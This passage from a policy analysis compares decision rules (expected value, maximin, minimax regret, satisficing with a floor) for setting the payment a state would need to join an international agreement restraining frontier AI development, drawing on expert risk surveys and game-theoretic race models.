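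Mogensen and Thorstad find a partial answer in voting theory by treating each possible probability estimate as a voter. Under Starr's rule, each voter votes only for its favourite option. If 60% favour a climate policy that combines a tax with subsidies and 40% favour a tax alone, the combination wins. If someone then proposes two versions of the combination, its supporters may split evenly, and the tax alone wins with 40% against 30% for each version. Under robust satisficing, each voter approves every option that is good enough, so similar options don't take votes from each other.

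This advantage depends on a fixed standard of "good enough". RDM researchers usually measure success by regret, as in the eight-future example, so a new option can turn a pass into a failure. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore recommend an absolute threshold. The joint AI programme that raised the minimax regret payment leaves the floor payment at 30, because the programme doesn't affect whether restraint passes and itself falls below the floor.

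They also think regret is a poor measure of catastrophe. If a runaway greenhouse effect made the Earth uninhabitable and nobody could have prevented it, every option would have zero regret, even though the result would be a catastrophe. Judging outcomes against a fixed floor avoids this mistake.

The comparison with voting supports satisficing only against Starr's rule. Mogensen and Thorstad acknowledge that another voting method, one without a threshold, might work better than either. They also do not expect experience to settle the matter soon, because the methods are recent and their long-term results are decades away. A government therefore has to judge a floor mainly by whether the reasoning behind it is convincing.

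### Where to set the floor

Experiments on fairness suggest that many people favour a minimum income. The political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer asked groups to agree on a principle for distributing income before the members knew how much each would receive. Most groups chose to maximise the average as long as nobody fell below a minimum. They preferred this to maximising the average with no minimum, and to Rawls's principle of making the worst-off people as well off as possible.

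The experiments concerned shares of income and show what people find acceptable, which may differ from what a government ought to do about a risk of extinction. But the members were uncertain about their own position, and most wanted protection from a very bad result without giving up every chance of a better one. Their principle also provides something satisficing lacks, a way to choose among options that meet the floor.

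The table gives the payment required at different floors if a government adopts this rule and uses the illustrative probabilities to choose among the options that pass.

| Floor | Does developing pass? | Required payment |
|---|---|---|
| −100 | Yes | 25.5, from expected value |
| −99 | No | −59 |
| −40 | No | 0 |
| −10 | No | 30 |
| 0 | No | 40 |
| 10 | No | 50 |

With a floor of −100, the catastrophe is just acceptable, so expected value decides and the state wants 25.5 to join. With a floor of −99, the rule excludes developing, and the state would pay up to 59 to join. One unit matters this much because the rule treats every result below the floor as unacceptable, however close it comes. If nobody can say exactly how bad the catastrophe would be, a floor near its value is a poor basis for policy.

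Above −99, the payment rises by one unit for each unit added to the floor. At a floor of 0, meaning the state accepts no loss in any scenario, the payment is 40. A guarantee against a breach is enough for floors up to 0, but at a floor of 10 the state needs 10 in every scenario and another 40 after a breach.

A negotiator therefore has a reason to overstate the floor. The other side can't observe how much loss a government would accept. A state that claims a floor of 10 when its true floor is −10 asks for 20 more than it needs. Tying the floor to something both sides can examine, such as the state's estimated position if it had kept developing, would make exaggeration harder.

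### When no payment is enough

A floor protects against losses but does not account for missed opportunities. A government that also wants to avoid missing opportunities could add another standard, such as a result of at least 100 if AI proves transformative. If benefits from the agreement count towards that total, the required payment rises to 100.

Some governments might refuse to count them. A country might insist on keeping some chance that AI will cure diseases that kill its people, and accept no sum of money instead. In Jones's model, too, money could not replace longer lives when the risk of extinction was low enough. Schwartz and Schuldenfrei, in *Why Rational Choice Theory Should Not Be the Standard for Good Decisions*, object more generally that putting numbers on a decision leaves out many aspects of it.

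For a government with both requirements, developing fails because of the catastrophe, and permanent restraint fails because it gives up the transformation. Raising the payment doesn't help. The government can lower one of its standards, or the negotiators can change the offer to include a share in any transformation.

A temporary agreement could do this. In the earlier example, where a pause loses the state a quarter of the gains, the state would still collect 150 of the 200 if AI proved transformative. With a guarantee of 30 after a breach, the pause would meet both requirements without any regular payment, provided that development was safe when it resumed. If the risk of catastrophe remained when the pause ended, the state would face the same choice again.

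## Which probabilities and extreme scenarios a government may use

On the payoff table, a state needs 50 to accept restraint under minimax regret and would give up 60 for it under maximin. Part of that gap comes from a disagreement about what a government can claim to know. Both rules ignore the odds of an AI catastrophe even when a government has usable ones, while the expected value rule depends on an invented number when it has none. Two governments using the same rule can also disagree if they differ on how extreme the best and worst futures are, or on which futures to consider.

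### Whether choices imply probabilities

Friedman's view that choices always reveal probabilities comes from Savage, who claimed more than that anyone can guess a number. *Foundations of Statistics* (Savage 1972) starts with a person's preferences between options and requires them to be consistent. Someone who prefers A to B and B to C, for example, should not prefer C to A. A businessman who would buy a property whichever party won the next election should buy it without waiting for the result. Savage proved that anyone whose preferences meet seven conditions of this kind chooses as if they assigned a single probability to each event and maximised expected utility.

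The proof also suggests a way to measure the probabilities. Suppose an official can choose between a prize that depends on a rival breaking the AI agreement and the same prize for drawing a red ball from an urn of 100 balls. If the official is indifferent when ten of the balls are red, the official's probability of a breach is 10%. People's first answers are often inconsistent, and their probabilities may not add up to 1. Savage's followers would have them revise their answers until they are consistent. Sceptics reply that someone who forgot those answers and started again might arrive at quite different probabilities.

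An official's choices between bets also can't show how likely they think human extinction is, because nobody would be left to collect a prize that depends on it. One of Savage's conditions excludes such cases by requiring that someone who prefers one result to another never becomes indifferent between them on learning which event has occurred. Officials could bet on smaller disasters instead, but they would have to use judgement to get from those bets to a probability of extinction.

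Savage used his conditions to check his own decisions, much as one uses logic, and admitted that he could not really refute someone who preferred to follow personal taste. The conditions make a person's probabilities consistent but not necessarily accurate. One government could satisfy all seven while assigning catastrophe a 1% chance, and another while assigning it 60%. Elster and Sunstein accept that choices imply such numbers but deny that this is a reason to act on them. Their objection is strong when the only support for a probability is the choice that revealed it, and weaker when the probability comes from evidence that other people can examine.

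Most governments probably have a range of probabilities, so how much the dispute matters for frontier AI depends on how wide that range is.

### Estimates of catastrophe

Keynes observed that people who don't know the odds tend to assume the future will resemble the past, current opinion is already correct, or the average view of other people is better than their own. He thought all three methods were liable to collapse. Winter and Bullock use the first when they appeal to the good record of earlier technologies, and a government that relies on a survey of experts uses the third.

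The largest such survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024), questioned 2,778 researchers who had published in top AI venues. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted one of its questions for an audience at Harvard. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers a standing panel of AI experts, along with members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate predictions.

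| Who answered | When | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Audience at a Harvard event | More than two years later | The same, with the word "unimpeded" added to the question | Median between 40% and 60%, mean 50.5% |
| AI experts, assuming slow AI progress to 2030 | 19 May–10 June 2026 | AI-related deaths of over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | Median 2% |
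| AI experts, assuming rapid AI progress to 2030 | 19 May–10 June 2026 | The same | Median 10% |

These estimates measure different things. Unlike the 2023 survey's question, the Forecasting Research Institute's question leaves out a future in which people survive but permanently lose control. The Harvard audience chose to attend a talk on the subject, so its answers are weak evidence of what experts think. In the 2023 survey, the mean is three times the median because a minority of respondents gave very high figures, and a government would have to decide which to use.

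Individual estimates vary even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures from 10–20% for Geoffrey Hinton to 99.9% for Roman Yampolskiy, both computer scientists, and notes that many experts give no time frame and define "doom" differently. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Klainerman cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who put the risk of extinction at about 50% without naming a period, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly put it at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

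The payoff table needs a condition like Williams's, because its catastrophe row should contain the chance of disaster if states go on developing AI. An expert who expects governments to step in will give a lower overall figure, and a government that used that figure to justify continued development would be relying on the restraint it had rejected. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites a 2023 survey result that is closer to what the table needs. Assuming that people develop AI that outperforms them at every task, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

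With the original payoffs, the differences between the expert medians change the expected-value payment only a little. Suppose that any increase in the chance of catastrophe reduces the chance of ordinary technology by the same amount. The required payment is then about 44 at a 2% chance of catastrophe, 41 at 5% and 36 at 10%, and it reaches zero only at about 44%. The odds matter more to a government that expects a larger loss from catastrophe. If the loss is 1,000 instead of 100, the state needs to receive about 26 at a 2% chance but would pay about 54 at 10%. The payment is zero at about 4.6%, close to the median in the 2023 survey.

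### Estimates of growth, and the record of earlier forecasts

The evidence on transformation is thinner. The growth of 20–30% a year that Growiec and Prettner discuss is a projection from the pace of computing hardware, and it depends on how easily machines can replace people. In the growth models they use, if people and machines mainly complement each other, the supply of human labour limits output, and adding machines can't sustain growth by itself. If machines replace people easily enough, adding machines is enough to sustain growth. Growiec and Prettner also mention that productivity may stagnate or even fall for a long time while firms reorganise around AI, which would look much like the ordinary-technology row.

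Their forecasts for the arrival of such AI come from different methods. The 2027 date comes from individual authors, 2032 was the median on the forecasting site Metaculus in April 2026, 2033 and 2040 come from models, and 2047 comes from Grace and colleagues' survey. None of these forecasts gives a probability that the economy will grow 25% a year. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel left the benefits of AI for its next round of questions.

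A published figure that looks like the probability of an event may measure something else. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* at first appeared to give a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. The institute corrected the wording after criticism from readers. The average expert had predicted that 23% of the panel would say in 2030 that AI most closely resembled the rapid scenario. An expert who was certain that 23% of the panel would choose that scenario would give the same answer as one who saw a 23% chance that the whole panel would choose it.

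Earlier forecasts also give some idea of how far to trust the current ones. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey behind Grace and colleagues' results ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In the 2022 round, researchers saw an even chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2060. In the 2023 round, that date was 2047. The two forecasts are 13 years apart, so at least one was far off. In 2023, the researchers also gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI could build a payment-processing site from scratch. That forecast looks cautious, because AI agents already build working websites.

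Older predictions about superintelligence can't be checked yet. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. The experts expected superintelligence within 30 years of machines reaching roughly human-level intelligence.

If experts tend to underestimate the speed of progress, they probably underestimate the chances of both catastrophe and transformation. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts thought catastrophe five times as likely under rapid progress as under slow progress, and rapid progress would also make transformation more likely. On the payoff table, moving ten percentage points of probability from ordinary technology to each extreme raises the expected-value payment from 25.5 to 34.5, because the gain from transformation is twice the loss from catastrophe.

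### How the size of the extremes changes each payment

The next table keeps the original probabilities and changes the size of the extremes. Its first column repeats the payments from the sections on each rule.

| Rule | Original payoffs | Transformation ten times larger | Catastrophe ten times larger | Both ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 25.5 | 385.5 | −154.5 | 205.5 |
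| Maximin | −60 | −60 | −960 | −960 |
| Minimax regret | 50 | 950 | −400 | 500 |
| Satisficing, floor of −10 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Under expected value, the larger transformation adds 1,800 units with probability 0.2, which raises the payment the state needs by 360. The larger catastrophe lowers it by 180. With both changes, the state needs a payment of 205.5, because the two extremes are equally likely and the gain is still twice the loss.

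As before, only changes to the catastrophe affect the maximin payment. The minimax regret payment moves by half of each change, and the expected-value payment by a fifth.

The payments for the first three rules never settle if both extremes keep growing. With both at 100 times their original size, the state would need about 2,000 under expected value and 5,000 under minimax regret, but would pay 9,960 under maximin. A government has to stop enlarging the extremes at some point, and that choice largely determines the payment, just as the cut-offs *A* and *B* determined the mean of a fat-tailed distribution.

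The constant 30 in the last row depends on a different cut-off, the loss from a breach. If a state that had restrained lost 400 instead of 40 in a breach, the floor payment would rise to 390. The payment would also rise to 61.5 under expected value, 300 under maximin and 145 under minimax regret.

Robust decision-making has no single payment to put in the table. Its cut-off is the range of futures that analysts agree to test.

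### Who decides which threats are realistic

A government can also remove an extreme scenario from the list. Gardiner's requirement that threats be "realistic" does this for maximin, and any list of scenarios needs a similar test. The table shows the required payments if the government removes one row and scales up the remaining probabilities so they add up to 1.

| Rule | All four scenarios | Without catastrophe | Without transformation |
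|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 25.5 | 56.9 | −18.1 |
| Maximin | −60 | 30 | −60 |
| Minimax regret | 50 | 102.5 | −35 |
| Satisficing, floor of −10 | 30 | Developing also meets the floor | 30 |

If officials judge the catastrophe unrealistic, a state using maximin would need a payment to join, where before it would have paid. The minimum acceptable outcome would no longer rule out developing AI, so the government would need a second rule to choose. If officials instead judge transformation unrealistic, the state would pay to join under both expected value and minimax regret. So in at least some cases, the people who screen the scenarios have more influence over the payment than those who pick the rule.

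Past judgements of what was realistic give little reason for confidence. Gardiner thought that genetically modified crops fitted his principle as well as climate change did, and Elster applied similar reasoning to nuclear power. Sunstein says that both examples now look badly out of date, though he thinks the general argument still holds.

Expected value depends on an unexplained choice of scenarios as much as maximin does, even though it is supposed to draw on everything a government knows. Savage thought that people can apply his theory of expected utility only by considering a "small world" of relevant possibilities, and wrote that he could not formulate criteria for choosing one. He regarded the choice as a matter of judgement and experience on which there is considerable agreement in practice. Frontier AI lacks the agreement that may exist about a decision like buying a property.

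Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, argue that nobody can list the possible AI catastrophes in full. When regulators assess a new drug, they know what liver damage looks like and have to find out how often the drug causes it. With frontier AI, they do not know all the kinds of harm to look for. Insurers often describe total losses over a period *t* as

X(*t*) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(*t*),

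where N(*t*) is the number of disasters in the period and each Z is the loss from one of them. To use the formula, an insurer needs to know how large the losses from a disaster tend to be, and so has to know something about what could go wrong.

Carpenter and colleagues divide disasters into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined. Estimates from past experience cover only the first group. Carpenter and colleagues propose that one team write detailed accounts of possible disasters, that a separate team of insurance underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each, and that both teams repeat this regularly. Over time, more disasters would move from the unimagined group to the imagined one.

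American terrorism insurance provides a precedent. In 2024, a federal programme required insurers to estimate their losses from a scenario in which a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta. The scenario specified the wind speed and the street corner. Officials had to decide that the attack was worth pricing, but they did not have to claim that it was likely.

This division of labour would make it harder for one group to fix the payment by controlling the list. Carpenter and colleagues also expect the process to restrain exaggerated fears, because people will find it harder to give an implausible disaster much weight if they have to spell out every step. But underwriters have no record of AI disasters to check their judgments against, and the process can't show how many possibilities remain unimagined. It also covers only harms. A government that used it for an AI agreement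 would have to give possible successes the same attention, or its list would gain only harms, which would lower the payments under minimax regret and maximin.

### Why no rule meets every reasonable condition

Logic alone doesn't pick out one rule for a government without agreed probabilities, as the mathematician John Milnor showed. He began the work in *Games Against Nature* (Milnor, 1951), a RAND research memorandum, and published the result in 1954. He tested four rules against ten conditions that a choice made in complete ignorance of the odds might reasonably meet. The rules were maximin, minimax regret, Hurwicz's rule and a rule associated with Laplace that treats every scenario as equally likely.

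All four rules meet six of the conditions. For example, each ranks every option and prefers an option that is better in every scenario. The rules differ on the other four conditions.

| Condition | Rules that break it |
|---|---|
| Adding an option never changes the ranking of the others | Minimax regret |
| Adding the same amount to every option in one scenario never changes the ranking | Maximin, Hurwicz |
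| Listing the same scenario twice never changes the ranking | Equal probabilities |
| If two options tie, neither is better than a coin toss between them | Hurwicz |

The first three conditions in the table can't all hold together. Milnor proved that any rule that meets the first two, along with a few basic conditions, must treat all scenarios as equally likely, and doing so breaks the third.

Each failure can change the payment for an AI agreement. The joint programme is an example of the first failure, and it raised the minimax regret payment from 50 to 75. The nuclear war is an example of the second, because the loss from the war is the same whichever option the state chooses. The war raised the maximin payment from −60 to 0.

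With equal probabilities for the four scenarios, the required payment is 33.75. If someone divides the catastrophe into two scenarios with the same payoffs, loss of control and deliberate misuse, the payment falls to 7. With three such scenarios, it falls to about −11, although nobody has learned anything new. Counting futures in robust decision-making has the same weakness, because the count also depends on how the futures are divided.

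A simpler example shows Hurwicz's failure on the coin toss. There are three scenarios and two options. One option pays 1 in the first scenario, the other pays 1 in the second, and both pay nothing otherwise. With a weight of a quarter on the worst outcome and three quarters on the best, each option scores 0.75, but a coin toss between them scores only 0.375. Some people would say this penalizes a harmless mixture. An optimist might reply that the coin toss removes the chance to look forward to a large win.

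Gustafsson (2022) argues in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature* that the third condition, which counts against assigning equal probabilities, is a problem for every plausible rule. The proof needs only three options. In the table, 2a and 2b are two halves of a single scenario.

| Option | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2a | Scenario 2b |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 1 |
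| B | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Option A yields 2 in scenario 1 and 1 in scenario 2, while option B yields 1 and 2, so someone with no idea of the odds should regard them as equally good. Splitting scenario 2 into 2a and 2b should not change that. Option C has the same payoffs as B, but with scenarios 1 and 2b swapped, so B and C are equally good too. A and C must then be equally good, but C is better than A in scenario 2a and matches it in the others. To avoid this contradiction, a rule must either let the splitting matter or give up another assumption that seems just as reasonable.

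Maximin, Hurwicz's rule and minimax regret all rank A and C as equally good, because they depend only on the extremes. That is hard to defend, since choosing C over A has no disadvantage. A rule that breaks such ties in favour of C must violate another condition. For example, if it compares next-worst outcomes, its ranking depends on how people divide up the scenarios.

Gustafsson considers treating two scenarios as distinct only if some possible option would turn out differently in them. This would be a principled way to divide scenarios, but it would probably produce an enormous number of them. Maskin (1979) also notes that people can describe the same world with many different lists of scenarios. In a negotiation, the parties could settle the matter in practice by agreeing on a common list, though they would have an incentive to argue about how finely to divide each scenario.

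These results don't count against the expected value rule if the government has real probabilities. One of Milnor's basic conditions is that the labels on the scenarios shouldn't matter, which is reasonable only for someone with no reason to think one scenario more likely than another. A government that has such reasons can drop that condition and keep the other nine. A related theorem from the same period shows that any rule meeting the first, second and fourth conditions in the table, along with some basic ones, selects only options that are best under some fixed set of probabilities. Someone who insists on those conditions therefore returns to Savage's position and has to explain where the probabilities come from.

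A strict floor breaks one of the basic conditions, because it can permit an option that is worse than another in every scenario.

### Evidence that would narrow the dispute

The version of US guidance on regulatory analysis in force until 2023 advised agencies to consider deferring a decision when uncertainty comes from a lack of data, but warned that delay has costs. Some of the missing data on AI could become available within a few years.

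One source of probabilities is forecasts that experts can check while there is still time to use them. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. Superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%. If such an event happens, the experts saw a one-in-four chance of it by 2031 and an even chance by 2035, which implies overall chances of roughly 15% and 31%. By then, governments would have some evidence of whose judgement to trust on small disasters, though less on large ones.

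The wording of such questions needs care. The experts also gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. This did not count as such a restriction because the company had already released the models.

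Tests of what AI can do are more direct but go out of date quickly. In a 2024 RAND exercise, teams played attackers planning a biological attack, and a language model made little difference to their plans. Carpenter and colleagues, who discuss the exercise, ask whether the same teams would later find a deadlier weapon or other ways to cause mass harm. Repeating the exercise with each generation of models would show a trend, which is more useful than any single result to a government deciding about future systems.

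For the transformation row, economists could watch whether output keeps growing in industries that add AI but no workers. If human labour still limits output there, the gain of 200 is probably too high, at least for the next decade or so. If it doesn't, Growiec and Prettner's projection becomes more plausible.

The loss from a breach of an AI agreement may be the easiest number to study, because studying it does not require anyone to build dangerous systems. States could run exercises to measure how long it takes to detect a hidden training run and to bring idle data centres back into use. The results would matter most to governments that use a floor, even if the parties still disagreed completely about transformation and catastrophe.

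## What changes if other states keep developing

The payoff table assumes that a state's restraint prevents the catastrophe and that a rival's breach is a moderate setback. If other states keep building frontier AI, the catastrophe can strike a country that has built none. If a rival's victory would be ruinous, restraint leads to the worst case.

### Three changes to the payoff table

The table below shows three versions of the restrain column, with the develop column and the probabilities unchanged. Under "shared catastrophe", other states cause the disaster and the restraining state suffers it too, though the payment still does it some good. In the next column, the payment is worthless in a catastrophe, as it would be after extinction. Under "costly breach", restraint still prevents the catastrophe, but the restraining state loses 150 instead of 40 if a rival breaks the agreement.

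| Scenario | Develop | Restrain, shared catastrophe | Restrain, shared catastrophe and worthless payment | Restrain, costly breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary technology | 5 | *c* | *c* | *c* |
| Transformation | 200 | *c* | *c* | *c* |
| Catastrophe | −100 | −100 + *c* | −100 | *c* |
| A rival breaks the agreement | −10 | −40 + *c* | −40 + *c* | −150 + *c* |

These are the required payments, next to those from the original table.

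| Rule | Original | Shared catastrophe | Shared catastrophe, worthless payment | Costly breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 25.5 | 45.5 | 56.9 | 36.5 |
| Maximin | −60 | Any positive sum | Tie at any price | 50 |
| Minimax regret | 50 | 100 | 102.5 | 50 |
| Satisficing, floor of −10 | 30 | 90 | No sum is enough | 140 |

### A catastrophe that restraint does not prevent

Maximin gives almost no guidance when the catastrophe is shared. Without a payment, both options have a worst outcome of −100. If the payment keeps its value in a catastrophe, one unit is enough to make restraint the better option. If the payment becomes worthless, the options tie whatever its size. A government that broke the tie by comparing the next-worst outcomes would compare the options under the breach and require a payment of 30 units to choose restraint.

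The minimax regret payment doubles because restraint no longer avoids any loss, so *L* in the half-difference formula is zero. The floor gives the strangest results because developing misses it as well, so the government is asking for 90 units as compensation for a disaster that its choice doesn't affect. If the government applied the floor only where its choice makes a difference, developing would pass, the government would have to decide by expected value, and the payment would be 45.5.

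Under expected value, the size of the catastrophe stops mattering when it is shared, because the state suffers the loss whether or not it joins. In the original table, a state facing a loss of 1,000 instead of 100 would give up 154.5 to join. With a shared catastrophe, it needs 45.5 in compensation to join, whether the loss is 100 or 1,000. Under this rule, even a government convinced that AI will probably kill everyone would gain nothing by stopping alone.

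Most states fall between these cases, because their restraint removes part of the risk. If the loss is 1,000, each ten percentage points of the risk that a state can remove lowers its payment by 20, so the payment reaches zero when the state can remove about 23%. A leading state could plausibly account for that much of the risk, but a state with no frontier developers accounts for almost none.

A country with little chance of reaching the frontier also gives up much less by signing. Suppose its own programme would gain it 1 if AI is an ordinary technology and 20 if AI is transformative, while a catastrophe would cost it 100 and a breach 40 whether or not it signs. It would need only 4.5 to sign under expected value and 10 under minimax regret. Its signing would do little to reduce the risk today, but it may stop developers from moving there later.

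### Defeat as the worst case

If a rival's breach would be very damaging, a government using maximin goes from accepting a loss of 60 in order to restrain to requiring 50 in compensation. Without that compensation, it should race under this rule. Two rivals that both consider defeat worse than catastrophe would both race, and neither could improve its own worst case by stopping alone, even though racing makes catastrophe more likely. If the loss from catastrophe were 1,000, the same government would accept a loss of 850 to restrain. Maximin's advice therefore depends on whether the government thinks defeat or catastrophe is worse.

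The payment changes less under the other rules. It rises by 11 under expected value, and under minimax regret it doesn't change until the breach costs more than 210.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) raises the possibility that AI could discover a "superweapon" that gives one state a strategic monopoly. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how a successful American national project could force other countries to submit to a US-led regime. If either is right, a loss of 150 may understate the harm of defeat. Others doubt that the winner would gain a decisive advantage, and there is no evidence to settle the question because nobody has built such a system.

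### Whether a rival's restraint changes the answer

Game theorists ask whether two states that both prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing can achieve it. In a prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, so an agreement is unstable without enforcement. In the kind of coordination game called a trust dilemma or stag hunt, each state prefers to hold back if it expects the other to.

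Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, model two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. One of them is certain to develop AI that can do most human cognitive work. The first to do so gains *A*, the other gains *B*, and if either accelerates, both bear a cost *D*. A country that keeps to the baseline against an accelerating rival has a chance *x* of being first, which is below one half. The race is a prisoner's dilemma when

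(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *D*.

Suppose *A* is 200, *B* is 50 and *x* is 0.3. Accelerating against a cautious rival is then worth 30, so mutual caution is stable only if the shared cost exceeds 30. If the winner had to give 50 to the loser, the gap between winning and losing would shrink from 150 to 50, and the threshold would fall to 10. Sharing benefits can therefore stabilise an agreement between leading states as well as attract states that are behind.

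In every version of the game that Abraham and colleagues analyse, a country wants to accelerate if it believes its rival will. This is because, as in the shared-catastrophe column, both countries suffer the full harm once the rival accelerates, whatever the first country does. The model understates what restraint involves, because even its cautious countries keep building AI.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post from August 2026, argues that mutual restraint is stable if the probability that a project ends in disaster exceeds a threshold equal to the value of winning divided by the sum of that value and the loss from disaster. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. It is two-thirds with the payoff table's values of 200 for winning and 100 for the loss from disaster, and one in seven with Jones's utilities for infinite wealth and extinction,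 the same figure as before.

How bad it would be to lose the race doesn't affect this threshold, as the post points out, but it does affect how confident a state must be that its rival will hold back. Suppose we use Jones's utilities and a 20% chance that a project ends in disaster. If losing to a rival is as bad as winning is good, a state should hold back only when it is at least 67% confident that the rival will too. If losing is three times as bad, it needs to be 80% confident. Fear of defeat can therefore prevent an agreement that both sides want, and inspections that raise confidence can help even if they don't change either side's payoffs.

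In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) also see a trust dilemma. They argue that the beliefs used to justify a race, that superintelligence would bring decisive military advantage and that states put survival first, also make the race self-defeating, because it raises the risks of great-power war and loss of control. In the RAND paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models the race with risks that accumulate over time and finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation.

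### Leaders, pursuers and distant states

The states in these models mostly start level. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allow one to be ahead. Each state either races, with a 15% risk that its AI escapes control if it wins, or pauses, which removes that risk but slows it down. A safe win is worth 1, and losing to a safe rival is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. Loss of control costs both states *D*. A state with a chance *p* of winning expects

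*p*(*s* − (1 − *s*)*D*) + (1 − *p*)(*r*(1 − *W*) − (1 − *r*)*D*),

where *s* and *r* are the chances that its own AI and its rival's would be safe, 1 after a pause and 0.85 after a race.

One analysis finds four possible situations between two states. Both may prefer to pause whatever the other does, both may race, or both may be willing to pause if they trust each other. In the fourth, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. A pause is easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller and when it is less certain who would win.

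Roussel and colleagues do not calculate payments, but their formula can be used to calculate them. The table assumes that the winner takes everything, that loss of control is twice as bad as a safe win is good, and that racing against a paused rival multiplies a state's odds of winning by about 4.5, as in one of their cases. Payments are shown as percentages of the value of a safe win.

| State's chance of winning if both make the same choice | Payment needed to pause if the rival pauses | Payment needed to pause if the rival races |
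|---|---|---|
| 82% | −29 | 4 |
| 50% | −5 | 19 |
| 18% | 9 | 9 |
| 5% | 5 | 3 |
| 0.7% | 1 | 0.4 |

A clear leader would give up a good deal for a pause that its rival also observes, and evenly matched rivals would each give up a little. If the rival races, a state in either position would need payment to pause. The laggard with an 18% chance wants about 9 whether the leader pauses or races, because a paused leader is easier to catch. More distant states want less, though the amount is higher if the leader pauses than if it races. A rival's participation therefore matters most to the states at the front, and the strongest pursuer may need the largest payment to join.

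How much the leader is willing to give up depends heavily on how a pause is defined in the model. A state that pauses can still win, with no risk, so the leader gives up speed but keeps most of the prize. This definition fits a temporary agreement better than a permanent one, under which the leader would lose far more.

Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly fear loss of control, which would make a moratorium more likely to serve their interests. The paper's evidence is mostly from 2023 and 2024, when the first AI safety summits and institutes appeared, and is of little use for judging the governments in power in 2026. The paper is a preprint, and two of its seven authors have ties to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

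### Participation and enforcement compared with money

In the payoff table, if enough other developers join that restraint does prevent the catastrophe, the required payment falls from 45.5 to 25.5 under expected value, from 100 to 50 under minimax regret, and from 90 to 30 with a floor. If the payment is worthless in a catastrophe, no amount meets the floor, and only wider participation can. Extra money also has to go to each member separately, whereas adding one major developer lowers the payment every member requires.

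A treaty could take effect only once named states have ratified it. Each signatory would then know that it was not holding back alone, although any of the named states could block the agreement or hold out for a larger share of the benefits.

How much enforcement lowers the payment depends on the decision rule. If quick detection and a right to resume development reduce the loss in a breach from 150 to 40, the payment falls by 110 under maximin or a floor, but only by 11 under expected value. If inspections halve the chance of a breach from 10% to 5%, and ordinary technology becomes more likely instead, the expected-value payment in the costly-breach case falls from 36.5 to about 30, and payments under the other rules do not change. A government that decides by the worst case therefore needs protection after a breach, while one that uses expected value also benefits from deterrence.

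States can also prepare for a rival's breakthrough without any agreement. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States become more resilient and develop ways to counter adversaries' AI-enabled military capabilities, without trying to win the race or slow it. In the payoff table, this would reduce the loss from a breach, so a policy designed for a world without restraint could also make restraint less risky.

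### How published strategies compare

Writers on national AI strategy disagree about which case applies. In *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies*, SammyDMartin, Bullock and Katzke (2024) compare three plans: cooperative development by several actors with safeguards, strategic advantage for one country or alliance, and a global moratorium. Which plan they prefer depends mainly on how soon transformative AI arrives and how hard it is to make AI pursue the goals its makers intend.

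If that problem is easy and there is plenty of time, they favour cooperative development. If it is easy or moderately hard and time is short, strategic advantage becomes more attractive, since the main danger is that a hostile state develops the AI first. This case resembles the costly breach. If the problem is very hard, they favour a moratorium, because any state's AI would cause a catastrophe shared by all. A halt then needs nearly everyone to take part.

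SammyDMartin and colleagues consider the moratorium the safest plan if it works, but also the hardest to bring about. They warn that a failed moratorium could be much worse than none, because it might slow the most cautious developers more than the others. *Against Coercion* (2026) calls an immediate freeze the safest choice in the abstract, but only if it is permanent and universal. That condition seems too strict for a temporary agreement that holds until development is safe, but it is a fair warning about an agreement that leaves out a major developer.

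Others put feasibility first. *Superintelligence Strategy* dismisses a voluntary moratorium as "more an aspiration than a viable plan" because it relies on every great power standing down. It also rejects a government project aimed at global monopoly because rivals would respond with hostile countermeasures. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* prefers a coordinated global halt to an American national project, light regulation of private companies, or a world in which states keep AI at safe levels by threatening to sabotage each other's projects.

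The threat of sabotage would lower the value of developing, so states would need a smaller payment to hold back. If the threat cut the gain from transformation from 200 to 100, the payment needed when the catastrophe is shared would fall from 45.5 to 25.5 under expected value and from 100 to 50 under minimax regret. But a failed threat might start a war, which the payoff table does not include.

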